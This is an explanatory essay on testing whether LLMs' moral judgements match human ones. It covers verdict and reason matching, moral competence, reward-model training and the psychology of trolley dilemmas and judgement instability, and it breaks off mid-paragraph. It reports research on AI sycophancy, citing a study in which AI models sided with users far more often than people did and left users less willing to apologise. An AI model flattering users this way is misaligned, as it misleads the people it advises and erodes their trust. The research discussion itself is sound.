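# Checking AI Moral Judgements Against Human Ones Without a Settled Theory of Human Moral Judgement

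## What does it mean for an AI's moral judgement to match a human's?

Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, now answer moral questions. Researchers usually check the answers by comparing them with people's. That comparison leaves much open, even in a simple case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie hides a surprise party. The example comes from UAB Reporter (2026), where the philosopher Joshua May explains a proposal that he and researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in *Nature* for testing the moral abilities of LLMs.

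Suppose a man tells his wife that he has to work late on Friday, when he will actually be hanging decorations for her birthday. He asks an LLM whether the lie is wrong. Suppose that 90% of people in his country would call the lie harmless, while 10% would call it wrong because they think spouses should never lie to each other.

### Verdicts, spreads, reasons and processes

A verdict is the conclusion of a moral judgement without the reasons for it. If the LLM answers "not wrong", its verdict matches the majority's but not that of the man's sister, who is one of the ten. Even this simplest kind of match therefore depends on which person or group the LLM is compared with, and people disagree about which group that should be.

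If 90% of people judge an act "not wrong" and 10% judge it "wrong", an LLM that always answers "not wrong" agrees with the majority but misrepresents the population. To match the spread of verdicts, it would have to answer "wrong" about one time in ten, or report the 90–10 split when someone asks what people think. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, draw on a scheme by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues that distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. A system shows distributional pluralism if its answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. It shows Overton pluralism if a single answer lays out the range of reasonable views, and steerable pluralism if it takes on whichever view the user asks for.

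The distributional version is an odd standard for advice. If 100 people split 90 to 10 on a question, each of them may have a settled view, but an LLM that gives both answers in those proportions contradicts itself, and whether the man is scolded depends on luck. Libert and colleagues count this kind of inconsistency as a defect, because a system whose verdicts on the same case split almost evenly treats indistinguishable situations in opposite ways. A researcher simulating an opinion survey, however, might want the LLM's answers to split as people's do.

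Two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons, or share a reason and reach different verdicts. The LLM might tell the man that his lie is fine because it is brief and his wife will be glad of it afterwards. It might instead tell him that the lie is fine because she will never find out, which is a poor reason and in this case a false one. His sister may agree with the majority that the party will delight his wife, but still think the lie is wrong.

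Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, ran an experiment that separated an adviser's recommendation from its reasons. They gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, but for reasons the participant ranked lower. The second appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched both the participant's values and the favoured option. When asked which adviser they would rather consult, participants picked the second in 40% of choices, about ten percentage points more often than the first. So people want more from an adviser than a matching verdict. However, the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire,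 so a participant's actual view of a given dilemma may have differed.

A justification is the set of reasons someone states for a verdict, which may differ from the process that produced it. One person might picture the wife's face at the party and feel at once that the lie is harmless, then supply an argument when asked. Another might work from a principle about consent. An LLM might reproduce a stock example, since a surprise party is a familiar exception to the rule against lying. All three could give the same verdict and justification, word for word, so comparing their written answers would not reveal the different processes.

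### Acceptability

A looser standard is acceptability, meaning whether people find an answer permissible or reasonable even if they would have given a different one. Suppose the wife asks outright where her husband will be on Friday, and he asks the LLM what to tell her. Most people would advise him to say he is working late. The LLM instead suggests saying, "I have something on that I can't talk about until Saturday." Hardly anyone would have thought of that reply, but most people might well find it sensible, and the sister might like it better than the lie. The reply would then be acceptable even though it doesn't match the majority's answer.

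In a test of acceptability, people rate an answer instead of producing one. Incompatible answers can then both pass, as the lie and the evasion do here. Libert and colleagues deliberately wrote test cases like this. In one, a program that monitors an industrial site detects a developing chemical leak. Its operator has told it to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent harm. The researchers consider both waiting and intervening morally defensible and give no credit for choosing either.

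Whether an AI's moral judgement is acceptable also depends on who is asked. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which 11 AI models took the user's side 49% more often than people did on the same questions. In a further experiment, more than 2,400 participants trusted the flattering chatbots more, and after talking to them were less inclined to apologise to the other party in a conflict. A husband who lies to hide an affair may accept a soothing answer that his wife would not.

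### Moral performance and moral competence

May, as reported in UAB Reporter, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. An LLM that tells the husband his lie is not wrong has performed well. Whether it is competent depends on what would change its answer. The verdict should change if the lie hid an affair, but not if the party were on a Monday, because the day of the week has no bearing on whether deceit is acceptable.

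The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on particular occasions. In human speakers, competence explains performance. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that it is unsafe to infer competence from performance in LLMs, because good answers in moral scenarios do not show that an LLM has the capacity that would normally underlie them. For example, an LLM that has often encountered the case of lying to keep a surprise party secret can judge it correctly without any sensitivity to why the party excuses the lie.

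Not everyone uses "competence" in this way. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken literally, this is broader than May's definition, because an act can accord with a principle that played no part in producing it. Freire and colleagues describe a much stricter usage, which reserves the term for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. They write that current LLMs have no moral competence in this sense. May's definition falls between these two. It does not require a system to care about the wife or to use a human process, since a system could respond to all the right features of the case by a route that no person uses. Nor does a human process guarantee competence, because a person could reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

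### Two formal definitions

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state two tasks that evaluations of AI morality tend to run together. They call one the value problem. For a moral question q and a population π, the task is to predict

P(j | q, π),

the probability distribution of the judgements j that members of π would give. In the running case, q is "Was it wrong to tell her he was working late?", π is the adult population of the man's country, and j is either "wrong" or "not wrong". A system solves the problem for this question if it predicts 0.1 for "wrong" and 0.9 for "not wrong". This is the spread of verdicts written as a formula, and it contains no term for reasons.

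They call the other task the norm problem. Given a question q and a moral theory T, the system must produce a judgement j and a justification r, where r is a valid derivation of j from the principles of T as they apply to the morally relevant features of q. If T is a simple utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no alternative would produce more wellbeing overall, the relevant features are the wife's pleasure at the party, the small chance that she feels hurt, and the lack of any lasting damage to trust. If the husband has no better way to make the party succeed, it follows that the lie is not wrong. If T is instead a strict theory whose single principle is that one must never assert what one believes to be false, the lie is wrong, because the husband asserts that he will be at work and believes that he will not be.

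That last derivation is valid, so a system that produced it would succeed at the norm problem for the strict theory, even though only one person in ten in π agrees with its verdict. The opposite failure is also possible. A system that has learned from many opinion surveys might predict the 90–10 split exactly but, when asked for the utilitarian argument, reply that the lie is fine because what happens in a marriage is private. That reply is not a utilitarian argument, because it doesn't appeal to wellbeing. This case supports Kierans and colleagues' conclusion that the two problems are independent.

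The norm problem is not really about matching people, because its definition refers to a theory instead of a human population. The definition adds a standard for reasons that does not depend on how many people agree. It does not settle which theory is correct, or whether the derivation r is what led the system to j. The hard part in practice is identifying the "morally relevant features". The same researchers point out that no general method exists for picking those features out of a new situation.

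### How an LLM comes to give moral answers

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust those values to make the network better at predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Advice columns, novels, sermons, forum quarrels and philosophy papers all contain moral judgements, and a network has to learn the patterns in those judgements to predict such text well.

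*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well the internal activity of models separates moral text from text about ordinary social norms. It found distinct patterns for five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) after pretraining alone. Later training altered these patterns. Freire and colleagues note that, in research of this type, being able to read information out of a network does not show that the network uses it robustly when it answers.

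After pretraining, developers usually train the model on human feedback. In the standard method, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then adjust the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because annotators choose between answers that a machine wrote, their choices are closer to judgements of acceptability than to verdicts of their own. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also links the method to sycophancy, the tendency of models to produce what appeals to the evaluator over what is true.

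According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models inherit value biases from the pretrained models they are built on. Enough preference data reduces these biases, but they are hard to remove.

No one enters a rule such as "lying to a spouse is wrong unless the lie hides a party" at any point in this process, but companies do write down what they want. Anthropic, which develops the LLM Claude, treats a long document it calls a constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a comparable Model Spec. Anthropic's earlier constitution was mostly a list of principles, but the company told Fortune (2026) that it now wants its models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

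Such a document shapes the model through training rather than running as program code. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an example in which Claude produces two answers to an invented request for relationship advice, and a separate copy of Claude grades how well the behaviour fits the constitution. This training changes the network's adjustable values, which nobody can read as a list of rules. An outsider can therefore learn from the constitution what the company intended, but has to ask the model to find out what it will tell the husband.

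### Advice and delegated action

Many people put such questions to LLMs. Anthropic drew a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% of these asked for personal guidance. Ethics was one of nine topics in its classification, though health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of the total. Some moral questions fall under those four topics. The husband's, for example, would probably count as a question about relationships.

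Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, examined 68,000 prompts from public collections and found that people increasingly handed personal judgements and decisions to LLMs between 2023 and 2026, often without realising it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes some conversations in which users repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing and adopted the AI's verdicts as their own standards. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call an LLM in this role an "artificial moral advisor".

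LLMs also run software agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages or making purchases on someone's behalf. Suppose the husband has given an agent access to his messages, and his wife writes to ask about Friday. The agent can tell her the lie, evade the question or leave it unanswered, and each choice affects her. It cannot lay out both sides and let the husband decide unless it stops to consult him. Libert and colleagues therefore define an agent's verdict as the outcome it selects when it acts.

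People seem to want something different from a system that acts for them. When Park and colleagues asked participants to imagine using the same three advisers for new tasks, preferences moved towards the adviser that matched both the participant's decision and reasons, although no adviser was consistently preferred. Participants wanted no AI adviser in 12% of choices when they would only consult the system, and in 38% when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and people may delegate more once an agent has access to their inbox.

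## How well is human moral judgement understood?

Psychologists have several accounts of how people make moral judgements, but none is generally accepted. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, report limited consensus even on which kind of computational model best captures moral thinking.

Much of the research relies on two imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway train is about to kill five workmen, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into the train's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but more people approve of pulling the lever than of pushing the man.

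### The main accounts

Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, explains the difference with a dual-process theory. He proposes that a fast emotional process leads people to condemn certain acts whatever their results, while a slow, effortful process lets them weigh consequences. On this account, the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction, which usually determines their judgement. Because the thought of pulling a lever doesn't set off such a reaction, most people judge that act by the number of deaths.

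In 2001, Greene and his colleagues supported this idea with brain scans and response times. Brain regions then associated with emotion were more active when participants considered cases like the footbridge. Participants who approved of acts like the push were also slow to answer, as though they had to overcome some resistance. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, doubt that this evidence is strong. The scans compared one kind of case with another, not people who approved with people who refused, so they could not show that the two answers come from different processes. Researchers in this tradition also tend to treat a refusal to push as a sign of emotional or rule-based thinking. But someone might refuse because she doubts that a man's body would stop a train, which is a judgement about consequences.

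If Greene is right, people who are tired, hurried or distracted should be less willing to sacrifice one person for five, because they have less capacity for the slow process. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 results on this question from 14,003 participants. The average effect went in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, even among cases like the footbridge, which many researchers consider the best test. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which participants favoured the sacrifice in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and in 45.3% when they had to wait before answering. But *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes several experiments that support Greene, in which people chose the sacrifice less often while holding a pattern of dots or a string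 of digits in memory.

Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett have each recast the two processes as ways of learning from reward and punishment. A "model-free" system stores a value for an action itself. After each experience it adjusts the value Q of action a by the rule

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)],

where r is the reward or punishment that followed and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the system learns. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people, α is 0.1, and each push earns a scolding worth −10. The value falls to −1 after one scolding, −1.9 after two and −2.71 after three. Eventually pushing feels bad even when it would do good. A "model-based" system instead works out what an action would lead to in the case at hand:

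V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o),

that is, the probability of each outcome o, times how good or bad that outcome is, added up. If each death counts as −1, pushing the man scores −1 and standing still scores −5. On this account people refuse to push because a lifetime of lessons about shoving outweighs the arithmetic. Few people have ever been scolded for pulling a railway lever, so nothing opposes the arithmetic in the switch case.

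The verdict therefore depends on how much influence each system has. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) note in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that this influence varies with time, experience, incentives, goals and the complexity of the task. Unless someone measures each system's influence beforehand, the account is consistent with either verdict.

Jonathan Haidt gives reasoning a smaller role. According to his social intuitionism, a quick intuition produces the verdict, and people mostly reason afterwards, to defend it and to win others over. Someone who hears about the footbridge feels at once that the push is wrong and then looks for an argument. Moral foundations theory, which Haidt developed with several colleagues, sorts these intuitions into the five kinds of concern mentioned earlier, such as care and loyalty.

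If feelings drive moral verdicts, disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, might make people judge more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, pooled 50 results and found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. This counts against strong claims that emotion causes moral judgement. It is less damaging to Haidt's main idea, which concerns intuitive responses to the act being judged rather than to something unrelated like a smell.

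John Mikhail compares moral judgement to grammar. People can tell that a sentence is ill-formed without being able to state the rule. Similarly, he proposes, they unconsciously divide an act into causes, intentions, means and side effects, and then apply rules like those of criminal law. One of these rules is the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harms as side effects that it would forbid as means. In the footbridge case, the man's body is the means of stopping the train. In the switch case, the workman's death is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the siding were empty.

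Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein propose instead that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. People compare an act with a mental template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and the better the match, the more wrong the act seems. The push matches this template closely. Gray and Schein argue that people who condemn acts that look harmless to outsiders, such as burning a flag in private, also see a victim, perhaps the nation. Under moral foundations theory, the same verdict would come from a concern for loyalty. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because people who already think an act is wrong may then look for a victim.

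Contractualist philosophers ask which rules people could agree to for their mutual benefit. Sydney Levine and her colleagues think ordinary people reason partly in this way. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) propose that people usually follow simple rules but sometimes override them, because the outcome would be better or because the people the rule protects would agree. For example, taking a colleague's coffee is theft, but it may be fine if she would gladly agree because she will want some of yours another day. People can check whether others could agree to an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which the researchers call universalisation. By this test, pushing a stranger off a bridge to save more lives is wrong, because if everyone felt free to do it, nobody would feel safe on a bridge.

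But universalisation does not settle the case by itself, because its prediction depends on which agreement people imagine. Suppose the six people had to choose a rule before knowing where each would stand. Each would be five times as likely to be on the track as on the bridge, so they might all agree to allow the push.

### Cases that separate the accounts

All these accounts can explain why people object to pushing the man, so only other cases can show which of them is right. In one, the man is standing on a trap door, and the bystander can drop him in front of the train by pulling a lever. His death is still the means of saving the five, but nobody touches him. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) used a version of this case in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*.

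Now add some history. The man and the five workmen belong to one crew. Every morning they draw lots for the post on the bridge, having agreed that anyone may open the trap door if that would save the other five. The accounts lead to different predictions about how people's judgements should shift:

| Account | Trap door, compared with the push | Trap door with the crew's agreement, compared with the trap door alone |
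|---|---|---|
| Greene: emotion and counting | More acceptable, because there is no physical push | Little change |
| Cushman and Crockett: learned values | More acceptable, because few people have learned to fear levers | Little change |
| Mikhail: rules about means and side effects | No change | No change, unless the agreement counts as consent |
| Gray and Schein: perceived harm | More acceptable only if the harm seems less direct | More acceptable only if the man seems less of a victim |
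| Levine and colleagues: rules, outcomes and agreement | No change | More acceptable |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. Mikhail's rules include a ban on harmful contact without consent, so applying his account requires deciding whether a man who draws a lot can thereby consent to being killed. Gray and Schein's account yields a prediction only once somebody has measured how much harm people see in each case. A researcher who measured this after hearing the verdicts could make the account fit almost any verdicts.

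There is some evidence on the comparison between the push and the trap door. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which ordinary participants' judgements depended both on physical contact and on whether a death was a means or a side effect. That result is hard to explain using only one of these factors. Greene's account could add a rule about means, and Mikhail's could add an aversion to touching, but someone would still have to work out how much each factor counts in a case that nobody has studied yet.

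### Wording and order

People's judgements also vary with details that seem to have no moral importance. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. When the researchers said the first programme would save 200 people, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it.

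*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this type with 49,564 participants. In studies that gave the two wordings to separate groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. The corrected effect is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one whose wording favoured the option would rate it higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The disease problem therefore exaggerates how much wording usually matters. Researchers also dispute whether the two wordings mean the same thing, since "200 people will be saved" might suggest that at least 200 will be.

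In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people for four types of framing effect, because comparing separate groups cannot show how many individuals would contradict themselves. They concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

The order in which people see cases also affects their judgements, even among experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who saw the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the two train cases alike, mainly because their judgement of the switch case changed. The order also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect afterwards. So the principle someone gives as the reason for her verdicts may depend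 on which case she judged first.

For their 2015 study, the same researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to consider other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The order and wording of the cases influenced the philosophers as much as the other academics. Neither the delay, familiarity with the problems, nor a stable prior opinion about them reduced these effects. A 15-second delay is a weak test of reflection, but many of these philosophers had known the train cases for years.

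Changing how people are asked to judge two acts can reverse which one they judge worse. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, that compared killing a person directly to save many others with killing a person indirectly to save only a few. Participants judged the direct killing worse when they rated each act separately, but judged the indirect killing worse when they saw both acts side by side. A likely reason is that the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with. Landy and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that people sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot to suit the task.

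Language has a smaller and more selective influence. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 46 samples with 9,672 participants. People were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read the case in a foreign language. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.32 in cases like the footbridge dilemma. The researchers found no effect on judgements of everyday moral situations.

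### The same question, asked again

In most surveys, people answer each moral question only once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, changing only the characters' names. Each dilemma asked whether someone should kill one person to save five, and participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"). On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale, answering yes one week and no the other. The rate ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas and was 10% for the footbridge case. More than half of participants reversed their answer to at least one dilemma.

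Changed answers would not be a concern if people had good reasons for changing them. To check whether they did, the researchers invited the same people back for a third session, and 241 gave usable answers. People who had changed an answer between the first two sessions were more likely to change again, which one would not expect if they had thought the matter through and settled it. Participants who reported changing their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for only about a sixth to a fifth of the changes. Some of the other changes may be measurement error, such as careless clicking by people who had nothing at stake in a hypothetical dilemma about a train.

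In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order each time. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

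In one of the easier repeated choices, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while the second would gain five years and had none. The first had also waited longer and was of normal weight. Participants chose the first patient 99.2% of the time. In a harder choice, the second patient would gain 20 years of life rather than 10 and be able to work longer hours, but the first had waited longer and had an elderly relative to look after. Participants split 53% to 47%.

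Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person made their own most frequent choice. Someone who always chose the same patient would score 100%, while someone who tossed a coin would score a little over 50%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% for each of the three easy choices and between 86% and 88% for the three hard ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six.

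Carelessness does not seem to explain the wavering. For the three hard choices, participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer than when they gave it. The researchers found a better explanation in how close the choice was. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each person gives every feature of a patient a weight β and adds up the differences:

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β(feature) × (A's value − B's value).

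P(A) is the probability of choosing patient A. If the differences add up to 2 in A's favour, the person should choose A about 88% of the time, and if they add up to 0, half the time. In the hard choices, people whose weights put the two patients close together gave less stable answers (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43). So a person can have settled priorities and still give different answers on different days when those priorities nearly balance.

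Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed in up to eight ways, including past violent crimes, drinking, dependent children and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Participants changed their answers to repeated choices about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when there were more considerations on each side. This limits how closely any AI's verdicts can agree with a person's.

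Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether their priorities had changed. On average, agreement between a person's models declined slightly as the time between sessions grew. Many people came to rely more on whichever feature they had cared about most at the start. A smaller group kept roughly the same priorities but answered the repeated choices inconsistently. Another 153 people changed both their answers and the importance they gave to different features.

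A list of someone's choices isn't enough to tell why their way of choosing changed. A woman who at first considers all eight features but by the fourth session looks only at years of life gained may have worked out what she believes, or she may be bored. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI should follow the change if she has worked out what she believes and ignore it if she is bored, but her answers could be the same in both cases.

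### Values for an adviser to follow

Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of variation undermines a popular design for an artificial moral adviser. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a system that would ask users for their moral principles and advise them accordingly, without human bias or inattention. A user who cared about animals, for example, would enter that commitment and get advice consistent with it.

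Such an adviser needs a set of values that holds across time and situations. Liu and colleagues argue that people do not have one. People's values compete, their model-free and model-based systems vary in influence from one occasion to the next, and they rebuild their preferences to suit the options in front of them. A user is therefore never free of these influences and able to enter her "true" values. Liu and colleagues add that this variation is not simply a fault for the adviser to correct, because it lets people respond to new social situations, in which different considerations may matter.

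Their other argument concerns what people believe about their own morality. Research on blame suggests that people consider whether someone caused a harm, whether he meant to or could have avoided it, and how bad it was. When they praise a good deed, these factors matter less and the motive matters more. Yet people generally believe that praise and blame do, or should, work in the same way. A manager who shares this belief might tell her AI adviser to apply one standard to both. If an employee raised a fortune for charity purely to impress his boss, the adviser would recommend praising him, since he caused a great deal of good on purpose. The manager might find this advice repellent, although it follows from her instruction.

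The kidney studies support part of this argument. If people had fixed values and applied them without error, they would not reverse themselves on identical choices. But the same people were almost perfectly stable on the easy choices. Boerstler and colleagues also compared models of the same person fitted to different sessions, and these agreed on about 80% of all possible choices. Models of different people agreed on about 74%. Even models fitted to an artificial participant who always followed one rule agreed on only about 88%, because 60 choices are too few to recover the rule exactly. People are therefore not perfectly consistent, but their judgements in one session are more like their own in another session than like other people's. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong summarise similar findings for the questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. When people took it twice, the correlations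 between their scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.82, depending on the study and the foundation.

An adviser might also be useful because people are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues reply that an external device will not change how the brain represents moral situations. That is true, but the device could still help, just as a shopping list helps people forget less without improving their memory. Their point about praise and blame is harder to answer, because it means that an adviser could follow a user's stated principles exactly and still give advice that she would reject.

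### What researchers can predict

Despite this variation, some findings are dependable. People usually judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm. They also tend to judge harm by action more severely than the same harm by omission, so snatching a life preserver from a drowning man seems worse than not offering him one's own. Liu and colleagues list both factors among those that affect judgements of what is permissible, along with physical contact and whether the harm was inevitable. The strength of these factors varies, however, and people rely less on information about causes and intentions when they blame members of another group.

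Some regularities also hold across countries. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had put three versions of the train problem to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people found it most acceptable to divert the train onto a siding and least acceptable to push the man off the bridge. Countries shared this ranking but differed a good deal in the share of people who accepted each sacrifice.

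With enough answers from one person, researchers can also predict that person's other answers. The best of Boerstler and colleagues' models of individual participants matched about 90% of their choices on average. But the researchers had decided in advance which facts about the patients could matter, and every choice was a new combination of those facts. If a patient had lost his kidneys by donating one to a stranger and later injuring the other, the model would have no weight for that, although a person would have an opinion about it straight away.

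No existing account can predict how many people would give each verdict on an unfamiliar case from its description alone. Such an account would have to identify which facts matter and how much they count against one another. The existing accounts offer candidates for those facts, such as physical contact, intended means, visible victims and prior agreement. But for the crew who drew lots, they do not specify how much the agreement should count against the horror of opening the trap door.

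## Can an AI's answers be checked without knowing how people reach theirs?

Psychologists cannot yet explain how people judge a lie, but most people can tell whether advice about one is sensible. This suggests a way to check an AI without waiting for the psychology: collect its answers, ask people whether they are acceptable, and rely on the AI if enough of them pass. The argument for doing so has three premises:

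1. People can recognise an acceptable moral answer without being able to explain how they recognise it.
2. Researchers can take a sample of an AI's answers and have people score them.
3. If an AI's answers agree with people's judgements on a large enough sample, they will also agree in use.

A brewery checks its beer in much the same way, with tasters who need no theory of taste.

### Recognising an acceptable answer

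The claim about recognition is the easiest to accept. The husband's sister can immediately approve of the LLM's suggestion that he put off his wife's question until Saturday, and the check requires only her approval, whether it comes from a feeling, a rule or an imagined agreement.

Checking an AI's answers against people's still requires asking people. In many sets of test questions, the compilers or a few annotators supplied a single "correct" answer to each question. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine such sets and collected answers from 117 people. Participants agreed with the official answer 72% of the time on moral permissibility and 88% of the time on a set of simple ethical questions. An AI with a perfect score on the permissibility questions would therefore have disagreed with participants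 more than a quarter of the time.

Participants answered by moving a slider from 0 to 100, and many confidently chose a point far from either end. Researchers therefore also have to decide how acceptable an answer must be to pass. They can do all this without knowing how participants reached their ratings.

### What a sample can show

Suppose researchers draw 300 questions at random from those that people really put to an AI, and raters find every answer acceptable. If the AI's true mismatch rate is p and the questions are independent, the probability of seeing no mismatch in n questions is

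(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI makes no errors on n questions, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the value of p at which an error-free run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 with logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 questions, the bound is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons, who may otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

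A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 mismatches in a million answers. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 answers without a mismatch are too few to show that. With 3,000 such answers, the upper bound falls to 1,000 in a million, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million such answers. The calculation also treats all mismatches equally, so a tactless remark about the party counts as much as advice that puts someone in danger.

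These figures assume that the test questions are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. For example, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 short, clear scenarios from an existing collection for *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. A real message from the husband might be long and one-sided, and leave out the fact that matters most. Snoswell and colleagues warn that existing evaluations focus mainly on matching human judgements and may not assess the moral reasoning that real use requires.

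Even a truly random sample is a poor test of how an AI handles rare kinds of question. If one question in 10,000 comes from someone who is planning to deceive a relative with dementia, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. The AI could answer all such questions badly and still pass. If people start asking about something new next year, this year's sample won't include it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point with school exams. An LLM that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same source, but it may still fail at other tasks that use the same concepts.

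### Two systems that pass the same tests

Two hypothetical systems that judge the husband's lie show how agreement on a sample can fail to carry over to other cases. System A estimates whether his wife would object if she knew the whole truth, and answers "wrong" if she would. System B searches for words such as "party", "balloons" and "decorations", and answers "not wrong" if it finds any.

| What the lie hides | System A: would she object? | System B: party words |
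|---|---|---|
| A birthday party that she will enjoy | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| The same party, on a Monday | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| An affair | Wrong | Wrong |
| A gambling debt | Wrong | Wrong |
| A birthday party, after she has begged him never to surprise her again | Wrong | Not wrong |

Suppose the tests include only the first four cases and hundreds of variations that change the venue, the cake or the couple's names. Both systems get a perfect score. Only the case of the wife who hates surprises separates them. A husband's lie to hide the dancing lessons he is taking to please his wife would separate them in the opposite direction, because it contains no party words.

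A tester who suspected System B's rule could expose it with one question, but there are a great many possible rules to suspect. If each case is described by just ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible combinations. If the tests cover 300 of them, 724 remain. A system could give either verdict on each of those, so 2⁷²⁴ different rules fit every test result. Most are absurd, but the results alone do not rule them out. To expect agreement on the remaining cases, the tester needs some reason to think the system follows a sensible rule.

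In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that resembles this example. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and reworded them slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. For instance, someone who "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" now did it "to shave him". In the US, 374 people rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four LLMs rated both.

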